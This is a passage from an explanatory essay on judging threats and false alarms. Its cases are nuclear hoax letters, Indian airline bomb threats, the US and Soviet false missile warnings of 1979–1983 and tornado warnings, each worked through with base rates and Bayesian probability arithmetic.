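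In August 1980 an extortionist demanded $3 million from a casino near Lake Tahoe after planting a real bomb there, with nearly half a ton of dynamite but no nuclear material. Technicians spent more than 30 hours examining and X-raying it, and evacuated the casino and the surrounding buildings before trying to disarm it. The bomb exploded and demolished much of the casino, but injured nobody. Evacuation was clearly right in this case because the technicians could see what was in the box.

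### How many threats were real

The published counts cover different periods and different kinds of threat:

| Source | Period | Threats assessed | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richelson | 1974–1996 | more than 100 | a dozen |
| Time | 1975–1996 | 110 | about 30 |
| Vantine | 1977–2002 | more than 75 | not given |
| Reed | 1970–2012 | about 350 | not given |

None of these sources reports a real nuclear bomb. Time's *Nuclear Ninjas* says all 110 threats were hoaxes, and Reed says virtually all of the 350 threats he counts were. Reed's total is larger partly because it includes threats to attack reactors. Time's figure of 30 deployments may include drills, since Reed counts about 30 "exercises and deployments" between 1975 and 1994.

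Harry Vantine, who led Livermore's counterterrorism programme, gave figures on extortion threats at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *Dirty Bombs and Basement Nukes* (2002). Of about 75 threats, 13 had arrived in the six months since the attacks of 11 September 2001, about ten times the earlier rate. The surge was weak evidence that the danger had risen, because hoaxers could be expected to write more letters after a famous attack either way.

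### The next letter after 100 hoaxes

Suppose that officials have assessed 100 nuclear threats and all were hoaxes. How likely is the next one to be real? The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for questions like this, now called the rule of succession. If s out of n cases have been real, the probability that the next one is real is:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no real threats in 100, this comes to 1/102, or just under 1%.

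The rule assumes that, before the first letter, every possible long-run share f of real threats between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of 100 hoaxes in a row is then (1 − f)¹⁰⁰, which is only 0.6% if f is 5%, so the record makes large values of f very unlikely. Weighting each value of f by this chance and taking the average gives:

∫ f(1 − f)¹⁰⁰ df / ∫ (1 − f)¹⁰⁰ df = [1/(101 × 102)] / [1/101] = 1/102

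Whether a probability of 1 in 102 justifies an action depends on that action's threshold. Suppose a nuclear explosion would cost $500 billion, counting the lives lost. Evacuating the city would cost $5 billion and avert half of the loss, so it's worth doing if the probability is above 1 in 50. A discreet search would cost $1 million and have an even chance of finding the bomb in time, so it's worth doing above 1 in 250,000. The letter therefore justifies the search but not the evacuation. If one of 102 such letters were real, evacuating for all of them would cost $510 billion to avert $250 billion in losses, while searching each time would cost $102 million.

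Tilden and Boyd point out that evacuations also almost always cause deaths, from traffic accidents and from moving the sick and elderly. Just as paying muggers attracts more muggers, a city that evacuated whenever it got a threatening letter would get more of them.

If an evacuation cost only $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 1 in 250, and a probability of 1 in 102 would be enough to justify evacuating. But it would still be better to assess the letter first if there was time. Suppose officials would judge 95% of real threats and 5% of hoaxes credible. A letter they judged credible would have about a 16% chance of being real, and one they didn't would have about a 1 in 1,920 chance. They would evacuate for about six letters in 102 instead of all of them.

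The figure of 1 in 102 is probably too high. Before any letters have arrived, Laplace's rule gives the first one a 1 in 2 chance of being real, which is far too high given how hard it is to get plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Suppose officials instead start as if they had already seen 10,000 threats, one of them real. After 100 hoaxes, their estimate is 1 in 10,100, which is too low to justify even the cheaper evacuation but high enough to justify the search. The later record also suggests that Laplace's rule overestimates the risk. After the first 100 hoaxes, it would have given a 71% chance of at least one real bomb among the next 250 threats, but none of the 350 threats in Reed's total is known to have involved a real nuclear bomb.

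The rule can give too low a figure for a particular letter, though, because it treats all letters alike. If the 101st letter comes with a vial of stolen uranium, the threat is more likely to be real than the rule implies.

### Dragonfire and the one percent doctrine

In October 2001, the CIA told President George W. Bush that terrorists might have obtained a nuclear weapon from the former Soviet Union, and that it might be on its way to New York. The report came from a source codenamed Dragonfire. The FBI and NEST began searching the city in inconspicuous vans fitted with radiation detectors. Tilden and Boyd describe a list of more than 900 places, including warehouses and self-storage units. When the searchers reached the end, they started again. Earlier accounts suggested that the CIA found the report was wrong and called off the search within weeks, but Tilden and Boyd say it lasted almost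 four years. The searchers never got a worrying reading.

According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney gave a rule for such cases in response to reports that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. If there was a 1% chance that this was true, Cheney reportedly said, the government had to treat it as a certainty in its response.

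The doctrine makes the opposite error to filtering, because it treats a small probability as certainty rather than as zero. With the illustrative figures above, a precaution that averts half the loss is worth up to $2.5 billion if the chance of an explosion is 1%, and up to $250 billion if the explosion is certain. The doctrine would therefore justify spending up to 100 times too much. It would also give a 1% threat the same priority as a 90% one, and it offers no guidance when the response itself has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

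Both errors also make it hard to learn, because by Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero or lower a probability of one. If each search of New York had a 50% chance of finding a bomb that was there, ten searches that found nothing should reduce a 1% estimate to about 1 in 100,000. An official who was certain there was a bomb would conclude that the searchers had missed it.

The sensible idea behind the doctrine is that 1% is a very high probability for a nuclear explosion and justifies a great deal of effort. But the ordinary calculation already shows this, without pretending that the bomb is certain. NEST's entire budget was $260 million in 2023, so four years at that level would cost about $1 billion, less than the $2.5 billion that a 50% chance of averting the whole loss would be worth.

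The pretence matters more when the proposed response is drastic. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a journal article, argues that exaggerating the threat encourages extreme policies such as warrantless wiretapping and preventive war, and distracts governments from the routine work of securing nuclear materials. Securing those materials is useful whichever warnings are true.

### The Indian airline hoaxes

In October 2024, anonymous social media users, mostly on X, began threatening Indian flights in large numbers. More than 510 flights received bomb threats in two weeks, all of them hoaxes, according to Rediff's *New rules* (2024). Airlines received 728 threats in 2024, up from 71 in 2023, according to *Threats to Airlines* (2025) from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation. A count that also includes airports had reached 999 by mid-November 2024, according to Malay Mail's *India’s airlines and airports see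 record 999 bomb hoax threats in 2024* (2024). News On AIR's *Around 1,000 hoax bomb threats received in 2024* (2024) reports that a minister told parliament the authorities had found no real threat at any airport or on any aircraft.

A committee of security officials, police and airline staff meets at the airport to classify each threat as "specific" or "non-specific". A specific threat can mean diverting the aircraft, parking it in an isolation bay and searching the passengers and their belongings again. A security officer told the Press Trust of India that messages naming flight numbers had previously counted as specific. This made disruption very easy, since anyone can look up a flight number.

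On 19 October, the regulator told the committees to consider more than the wording. They now ask:

- who is making the threat, and whether the person or group has links to a terrorist organisation;
- what the motive might be, and whether the political situation makes an attack more likely;
- whether the account is verified, anonymous or pseudonymous, and whether it has threatened other flights;
- whether there is a VIP on board.

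Within days, the committees had dismissed threats to more than 400 flights as hoaxes.

Some of these criteria are better evidence than others. Anonymity is a weak sign of a hoax, because a real bomber also has reasons to hide. Threatening many flights at once is a stronger sign. If an account names 50 flights and its owner has planted one bomb, each flight has a 1 in 50 chance of carrying it, and the chance is lower once we allow for the likelihood that there is no bomb. We learn little about the author's honesty from a VIP being on board, but a VIP may make the flight a more likely target. The Pioneer's *Bomb Threat Assessment Committee set up* reports that if a VIP on the flight has recently received a threat, the committee activates the full security procedure.

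Past hoaxes alone would not have settled whether to divert, because the answer also depends on how likely officials thought a real threat was to begin with. The ministry counted 833 hoaxes between 2020 and February 2025. Suppose that diverting and searching an aircraft costs $300,000 and, if the threat is real, averts half of a $1 billion loss. Diverting is then worthwhile when the chance of a real threat is above about 1 in 1,670. Laplace's rule puts the chance for the next threat at 1 in 835, so every threatened flight should divert. If officials start instead from the equivalent of one real threat in 10,000, their estimate after 833 hoaxes is about 1 in 10,800, and no flight should divert without further evidence. The additional criteria are useful because they provide such evidence.

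The wave soon subsided. Airlines received 24 threats between January and 25 March 2025, according to WebJosh's *Airlines received 24 hoax bomb calls this year till March 25* (2025). That is about 100 a year, higher than in 2023 but about a seventh of the 2024 total. Police had arrested 13 people over the 2024 hoaxes, according to ETV Bharat's *Govt Says 13 People Arrested For Hoax Bomb Threats To Airlines* (2025), and 20 to 25 accounts had lost access or faced restrictions. Some hoaxers may also have lost interest once their messages stopped turning aircraft around. The figures don't show which of these contributed most to the decline.

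### Is triage a kind of filtering?

Triage, at least as the American and Indian officials describe it, is an alternative to filtering. They examine each threat, however briefly, and may act on it, which a policy of filtering does not allow. Even after the Indian rules changed, officials expected to declare some threats specific, according to The Siasat Daily's *Amid bomb threats, Indian airlines revise assessment protocol*.

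A committee that has dismissed 400 threats in a few days may stop examining them and start rejecting every anonymous message on sight. To outsiders, this would look the same as careful assessment. British police guidance, ProtectUK's *Bomb threats* (2020), says that the vast majority of bomb threats are hoaxes, but that people should report every one, however ridiculous it seems. If the specialists who assess these reports are good at spotting real threats, the people who answer the phone don't have to be.

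It is hard to know how good the specialists are at triage. Their record of correctly dismissing hoaxes is excellent, but a person who dismissed every threat would have an excellent one too. There have been no real nuclear bombs to show how often triage would catch one. Exercises are the best substitute, but they can be too easy. In 1994, more than 800 people took part in a search for mock nuclear devices in New Orleans and disarmed two of them. Charles Beers, the senior Energy Department official responsible for NEST, complained afterwards that the organisers had aimed for "unrealistic success", partly by leaking a device's location. The responders had also found drawings of one bomb's firing system and failed to recognise them.

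## False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

Evacuating a city because of a hoax loses money and perhaps some lives, but a government that fires its nuclear missiles because of a false alarm starts the war it feared. American and Soviet officers had only minutes to avoid this mistake, since an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and one fired from a nearby submarine can take less.

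False indications of attack were routine in the United States. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, described three levels of emergency conference call. Duty officers held a missile display conference when satellites picked up something that needed explaining. If they couldn't rule out a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, there were 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America, but only four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

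### Training data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens showed a massive Soviet attack at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, as well as at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm in a memo to President Carter, which White House aide William Odom forwarded with a note titled *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A test scenario had got into the live display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the total at 1,400 missiles.

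SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the satellites and radars. Within a minute, officials at both places noticed that this data didn't match the display. The sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm, according to Brown. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

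Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also prepared to fight. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews boarded their planes. But Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for nuclear forces. He wrote the memo within two weeks of the event, though he also had a reason to reassure the president.

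Newspapers reported that the false warning appeared because someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says the warning came from software under test, which had "inexplicably" reached the live display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted the exact failure couldn't be reproduced.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Each message had spaces for the number of attacking missiles, and these normally contained zeros. In 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff couldn't see the false numbers they were sending.

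At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC staff phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. Even so, within two minutes of the first reading, the SAC duty controller ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their planes and start the engines. When the screen cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board.

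*False Missile Alert* (1980), another Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, reports that more false missiles followed. After six minutes, SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and it later showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts had different numbers on their screens. The Pentagon duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference, apparently to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. In response, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a standard precaution. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading.

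On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false missile warnings appeared again and SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from the declassified documents, criticises this decision because everyone already knew the system was producing errors. SAC also continued its alert for 13 minutes after the display conference had ended.

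### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The Soviet alarm came at a tense time. A speech by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, shows that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018).

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for the early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant-colonel on duty, and his crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also checked the satellite image, which didn't confirm a launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. A commission later blamed the software, which had reportedly misread the signal in difficult lighting.

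*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) lists the reasons Petrov gave. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Americans wouldn't start a war with only a few missiles, and that the new satellite system might be unreliable. But these reasons come from Petrov's own account, including an interview with the journalist David Hoffman in 2006, more than 22 years after the alarm. Soviet documents on such accidents are virtually nonexistent, so his account is hard to verify.

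Podvig thinks the usual story, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and the alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff. If the General Staff had believed it, the country's leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command" at that stage, which makes it physically possible to send a launch order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate.

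### Confirmation from a second kind of sensor

The American system relied on dual phenomenology, the principle of looking for an attack with two kinds of sensor that detect different physical signs. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, and radars track the missile itself, so something that fools one may not fool the other. According to Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence in October 1979 that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and it had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

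Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000, and an alarm from either sensor has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a real attack are:

- after one alarm: 1/99,999 × 1,000 ≈ 1/100, or a probability of about 1%
- after a second, independent alarm: 1/100 × 1,000 = 10/1, or about 91%

It is also informative if the second sensor detects nothing. If it would miss only one real attack in 100, the lack of a detection reduces the probability of an attack from 1% to about 1 in 10,000. Officers first have to know that the sensor is working, because an attack could begin by destroying it, so it mattered in 1979 that the satellites and radars were operating normally.

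We can multiply the two likelihood ratios only if the sensors' false alarms have separate causes. Suppose that each sensor detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one in 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. If the causes are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on one in a million such occasions. But if the signals pass through the same computer, a single fault can set off both alarms.

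| Share of each sensor's false alarms due to a shared fault | Probability of attack after both alarms |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even a small shared fault removes most of the benefit of a second alarm, and if every false alarm has a shared cause, the second adds no evidence. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the 1979 alarm didn't look like a local glitch. It appeared at three command centres, but all three were displaying the same test data, so they provided no more evidence than one would have. In June 1980, the screens disagreed, which helped officers recognise the fault.

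Petrov's visual check was partly independent of the alarm. The picture came from the same satellite system, but it bypassed the software that turned out to be at fault. Soviet radars would have been a better check, but they could detect American missiles only late in their flight.

### Preparing without launching

A single alarm that raises the probability of attack to 1% can justify starting a bomber's engines without coming close to justifying a launch. The earlier formula for the action threshold needs a small change here, because the main cost of launching arises only if the alarm is false. Let G be what a country gains by launching at once rather than waiting, if the attack is real, and let D be the damage done by launching if it isn't. Launching is better only if pG is greater than (1 − p)D, which means:

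p > D/(D + G)

If D is 99 times as large as G, the threshold is 99%, and even two independent alarms aren't enough. But if starting the engines unnecessarily does only 1/10,000 as much harm as starting them in time would prevent, the threshold is about 1 in 10,000, and one alarm is more than enough.

The value of G depends largely on whether a country can still retaliate after being hit. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet leaders therefore had little to gain by launching early. If they had thought that all their weapons would be destroyed on the ground, they might have put G as high as D. The threshold would then have fallen to 50%, and two alarms would have been enough to justify launching.

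Filtering out every missile alarm would have given the right answer in all three cases, and the Soviet rule of waiting for explosions before launching was close to filtering for that decision. But the officers looked for confirmation instead of ignoring the alarms, and the Americans also took reversible precautions. At a 1% chance of attack, the reply to the argument for filtering supports small precautions like these but not a launch, which Cheney's reported doctrine might have required.

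Repeated false alarms can still lead people to filter warnings. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. The others were right not to, but if they had stopped trusting such orders altogether, they would have ignored a real one too. After three false alarms in two weeks in 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that the experience should not cause "a real alarm to be ignored". As a compromise, SAC's new instructions required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct data from the sensors before alerting the crews.

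Reversible precautions also carry some risk, because the other side may notice them. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could trigger a Soviet one, an official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Sensible precautions could bring both sides closer to war if each treats the other's as evidence of an attack.

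### Survival as evidence

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' mistakes. But GAO, the auditing office of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The good outcomes alone can't settle this disagreement. If each serious alarm had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, there would still be a 73% chance of avoiding war in all three. Over ten more such alarms, the chance of war would be 65%. Also, if one of the three had led to war, there might have been nobody left to investigate it.

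Defenders of the procedures can cite better evidence than a tally of three incidents. Officers handled thousands of smaller incidents, and the inquiries explain how they recognised the false alarms. Podvig also describes a 1978 incident in which training data at a Soviet radar site showed a missile attack from China. A higher command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land, and nobody activated the procedure for retaliation.

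But these alarms were fairly easy to recognise as false because the other evidence was clear. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that a false alarm during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test could have gone much worse. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles in an exercise, and one appeared to follow an unusual path, which prompted a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed during that exercise instead of eleven weeks later, the sensors would have detected real missiles, and officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the 200 missiles displayed on SAC's screen.

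Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute away from calling the president when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The story is second-hand, and accounts disagree about whether it happened in 1979 or 1980. If it is accurate, the doubts that duty officers had within minutes took dangerously long to reach Brzezinski.

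None of these incidents tested how the officers would respond to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have dealt with an attack that began with stray and erroneous data. An enemy might introduce such data on purpose, so that the officers would mistake the first signs of the attack for another computer fault.

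## Tornado warnings and the cost of false alarms

Unlike military officers, who are trained to check every missile alarm, the public gets no training in how to keep responding to warnings that come to nothing. One argument for filtering is that heeding false alarms wears people out until they stop trusting any warning. Researchers call this loss of trust the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most closely in American tornado warnings. The National Weather Service, the federal forecasting agency, issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025 (Graham, 2026, *From Vision to Value*). The agency checks each warning against what happened.

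### How often the warnings are wrong

A tornado warning covers a particular area for a limited time. The agency counts it as a false alarm if no tornado occurs in that area during that time. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms.

The National Weather Service's current goals are a false alarm ratio of at most 71%, a detection rate of at least 72% and an average lead time of at least 13 minutes. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that the agency met the false alarm goal in nine of the twelve years to 2022 and consistently missed the detection and lead time goals. So about seven warnings in ten are false. If the ratio was 71% in 2025, about 2,100 of that year's warnings were false alarms.

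The detection rate and lead time are averages over every minute a tornado is on the ground, which can be misleading. In December 2022, a tornado in the Dallas area lasted 16 minutes, and forecasters issued a warning seven minutes after it touched down. People near the start of its path got no advance warning, but its official lead time is 2.65 minutes because people further along got some.

Since 2008, the agency has met its lead-time goal for the deadliest tornadoes, those in the top three steps of the six-step damage scale. The overall averages don't show this because about 97% of tornadoes rate lower.

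### Obeying a warning that is usually wrong

Suppose seven warnings in ten are false and that when a tornado does occur, it hits one in 500 homes in the warned area. The chance that a warning will be followed by a hit on a particular home is then 0.3 × 1/500, or 0.0006. Suppose also that someone in a home that is hit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, that going to the basement halves this, and that preventing a death is worth $10 million. The expected loss in a home that is hit is $10,000, so each person who shelters gains, on average:

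0.0006 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $3

Sheltering is worth it if it costs less than $3. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimated that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and valued that time at $2.7 billion, or about $11.50 an hour. At that rate, sheltering is worth it for up to about 16 minutes.

| False alarm ratio | Chance that a warned home is hit | Most that sheltering should cost | Time in the basement |
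|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 500 | $10 | 52 minutes |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | $5 | 26 minutes |
| 70% | 1 in 1,667 | $3 | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 1 in 5,000 | $1 | 5 minutes |

Even a perfect warning would be worth only about three times as much as one that is wrong seven times in ten, because most homes in the warned area escape anyway. How much danger a person is in can matter more than the false alarm ratio. If someone's home is flimsy enough to make a hit ten times as deadly, and there is a sturdier building next door, going there is worth up to $30, or more than two and a half hours of their time. A factory that loses $100 per worker whenever it stops its production line shouldn't stop even for a perfect warning, unless its building is unusually dangerous.

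These figures leave out injuries, and counting them would strengthen the case for sheltering. But the cost of sheltering is still too large to ignore. If everyone had sheltered for the whole of every warning between 1996 and 2004, sheltering would have had to save 270 lives a year, valued at $10 million each, to justify its annual cost of $2.7 billion.

### Where forecasters set the bar

Forecasters usually have to decide whether to warn before anyone has seen a tornado, based on signs such as rotation on radar. If they wait for stronger signs, they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. The National Weather Service missed its false alarm target in 2005 and explained that, with the technology of the time, a higher detection rate meant a higher false alarm ratio. It added that emergency managers and the media had called a higher ratio "tolerable" if it brought longer lead times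 and better detection.

Suppose that 1,000 of the threatening storms in a year produce a tornado, and that forecasters can choose between two bars for issuing a warning:

| | High bar | Low bar |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Tornadoes warned of | 600 | 750 |
| Misses | 400 | 250 |
| False alarms | 900 | 2,250 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 75% |
| False alarm ratio | 60% | 75% |

Lowering the threshold for issuing a warning adds 1,500 warnings, of which only 150 are correct. The extra warnings are wrong 90% of the time, compared with 75% for warnings overall, because forecasters have already issued warnings for the most threatening storms.

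The detection rate and false alarm ratio can change even when forecasters haven't changed their threshold for issuing a warning. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) shows that between 2003 and 2004 the detection rate fell from 79% to 75% and the false alarm ratio from 76% to 74%, as we'd expect if forecasters had raised the threshold. But in 2005 the false alarm ratio rose to 77% while detection stayed at 75%, so the forecasts may have been worse, or the storms harder to predict.

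Forecasters seem to have required stronger evidence before issuing warnings after the tornadoes of spring 2011, one of which devastated Joplin, Missouri. Detection rates and lead times declined afterwards, while the false alarm ratio fell slightly. Bewley and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but they cite *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) as evidence that forecasters were trying to reduce false alarms. Average lead time fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

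Whether this was a good trade depends partly on the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. In the example, 60% of the people in tornadoes' paths are warned under the high bar and 75% under the low bar. If 60% of those warned take shelter, 36% of those in the paths are sheltered under the high bar and 45% under the low bar. But if the extra false alarms reduce the response rate to 48%, the low bar also protects only 36%, and any larger drop makes it worse than the high bar.

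### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in the laboratory and described it in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Volunteers threatened with an electric shock that never came were less afraid when he threatened them again, though people who are less afraid of a warning may still act on it.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but a slightly lower rate did not significantly change how often they followed the advice.

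Casualty records provide the best evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (a typical difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Later summaries of their work sometimes give a larger effect, of 29% to 40%.

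That is a large effect, but casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that are hard to control for, such as how well houses are built or how easily people can reach shelter.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken any protective action. In their regression, a ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio reduced the odds of acting by about 18%, which would lower an 80% chance of acting to 77%. The same increase reduced the odds of sheltering, rather than doing nothing, by about 39%.

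Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false alarm rate predicted what people did, and thought this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link. Their study is often counted among those that found no cry-wolf effect because people's impressions of the rate didn't predict their behavior. They also urged significant caution, with good reason. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach responded. All the respondents to a given event lived in the same county, so the study compared only 17 places, which may have differed in many other ways. The false alarm ratio also included the year of the event. A real tornado would therefore lower a county's ratio and give its residents an obvious reason to shelter, which could produce the link even if nobody cared about past false alarms.

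A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the effect. In its four surveys, with a total of 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to shelter, perhaps because people who take shelter at every warning have more reason to remember the false alarms.

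The evidence suggests that false alarms may discourage some people from responding, but it doesn't show that they make people ignore warnings altogether. Bewley and colleagues found that the National Weather Service had no data on how the public responds to its warnings, so the agency can't settle the question from its own records.

Even a strong cry-wolf effect would be a poor reason for a resident to ignore tornado warnings. If Simmons and Sutter are right, the extra deaths happen when people who no longer trust warnings ignore a true one. Forecasters therefore have a reason to issue fewer doubtful warnings.

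### Why people underestimate false alarms

Trainor and colleagues asked people how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. Almost 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. Lim and colleagues also found that people overestimated how accurate warnings were, and that their estimates were unrelated to the actual false alarm ratio in their county.

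Part of the gap may come from the question. A county with one warning a year has few false alarms even if every warning is false, so a resident there can reasonably answer "2".

People also define false alarms differently from forecasters. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41% defined a false alarm as a justified warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% defined it as a warning given without good reason. Someone in the second group may not count a warning as false if there was a frightening storm but no tornado. Nobody announces afterwards that a warning was false, so people judge from what they saw and heard. Those who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer.

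If people judged warnings only by what happened to their own home, they would make the opposite mistake and think nearly all of them were false. In the basement example, 99.94% of warnings are not followed by a hit on a given home. The survey answers suggest that most people judge warnings less strictly.

This makes both kinds of study hard to interpret. Someone's impression of the false alarm rate may reflect how much they trust forecasters in general, so studies of impressions can't show what would happen if the actual rate changed. Studies of the actual rate avoid that problem, but it is less clear how the rate could influence people who don't know it. They might copy neighbours who no longer respond, or remember a few wasted trips to the basement without estimating a rate. The rate may also have no influence, and some other difference between counties may explain the results.

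### Smaller areas and more informative warnings

Until October 2007, tornado warnings covered whole counties. Forecasters now outline the area the storm is likely to cross. If this reduces the warned area to a quarter of its former size without leaving out the tornado's path, each home inside is four times as likely to be hit when a tornado occurs. With the earlier figures, the value of sheltering rises from $3 to $12. Three quarters of the people who would have been warned no longer lose time sheltering, even though the official false alarm ratio is still 70%.

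Forecasters have also changed the wording of warnings. Impact-based warnings describe the damage a tornado could do, and a "tornado emergency" is a separate, more serious alert. If people learn the difference, a false alarm about a weak tornado needn't make them doubt an emergency alert. This works only if forecasters can judge a tornado's strength in time.

Giving a probability would let people choose their own threshold for acting instead of relying on the forecaster's. A hospital that needs an hour to move patients could start at 5%, while a family with a basement could wait for 30%. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, people made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice when the forecast included a probability. The National Weather Service is working on adding probabilities to the software that forecasters use to write warnings, which could help forecasters even if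 the public never sees the numbers.

The agency is also testing a system called Warn-on-Forecast, which can give up to two hours' notice of a tornado, according to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026). But more notice isn't always better. Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier work by Simmons and Sutter in which warnings reduced deaths most when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead, while much longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. This may be because people assume a false alarm when no tornado comes soon and leave shelter too early. With two hours' notice, most families would do better to find their shoes, charge their phones and stay near the basement than to shelter the whole time, which would cost each person about $23 for protection worth $3 in the earlier example.

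## Swine flu in 1976 and the coronavirus in early 2020

Health officials have far fewer past cases to learn from than tornado forecasters do. Influenza caused only three well-documented pandemics (worldwide epidemics) between 1900 and 1976, so officials have almost no base rate to rely on when a new virus appears. They also have to decide quickly, because a vaccine takes months to make. In 1976, American officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. In January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) reported "no clear evidence" that a new coronavirus spread between people, a week before announcing that it did.

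### The outbreak at Fort Dix

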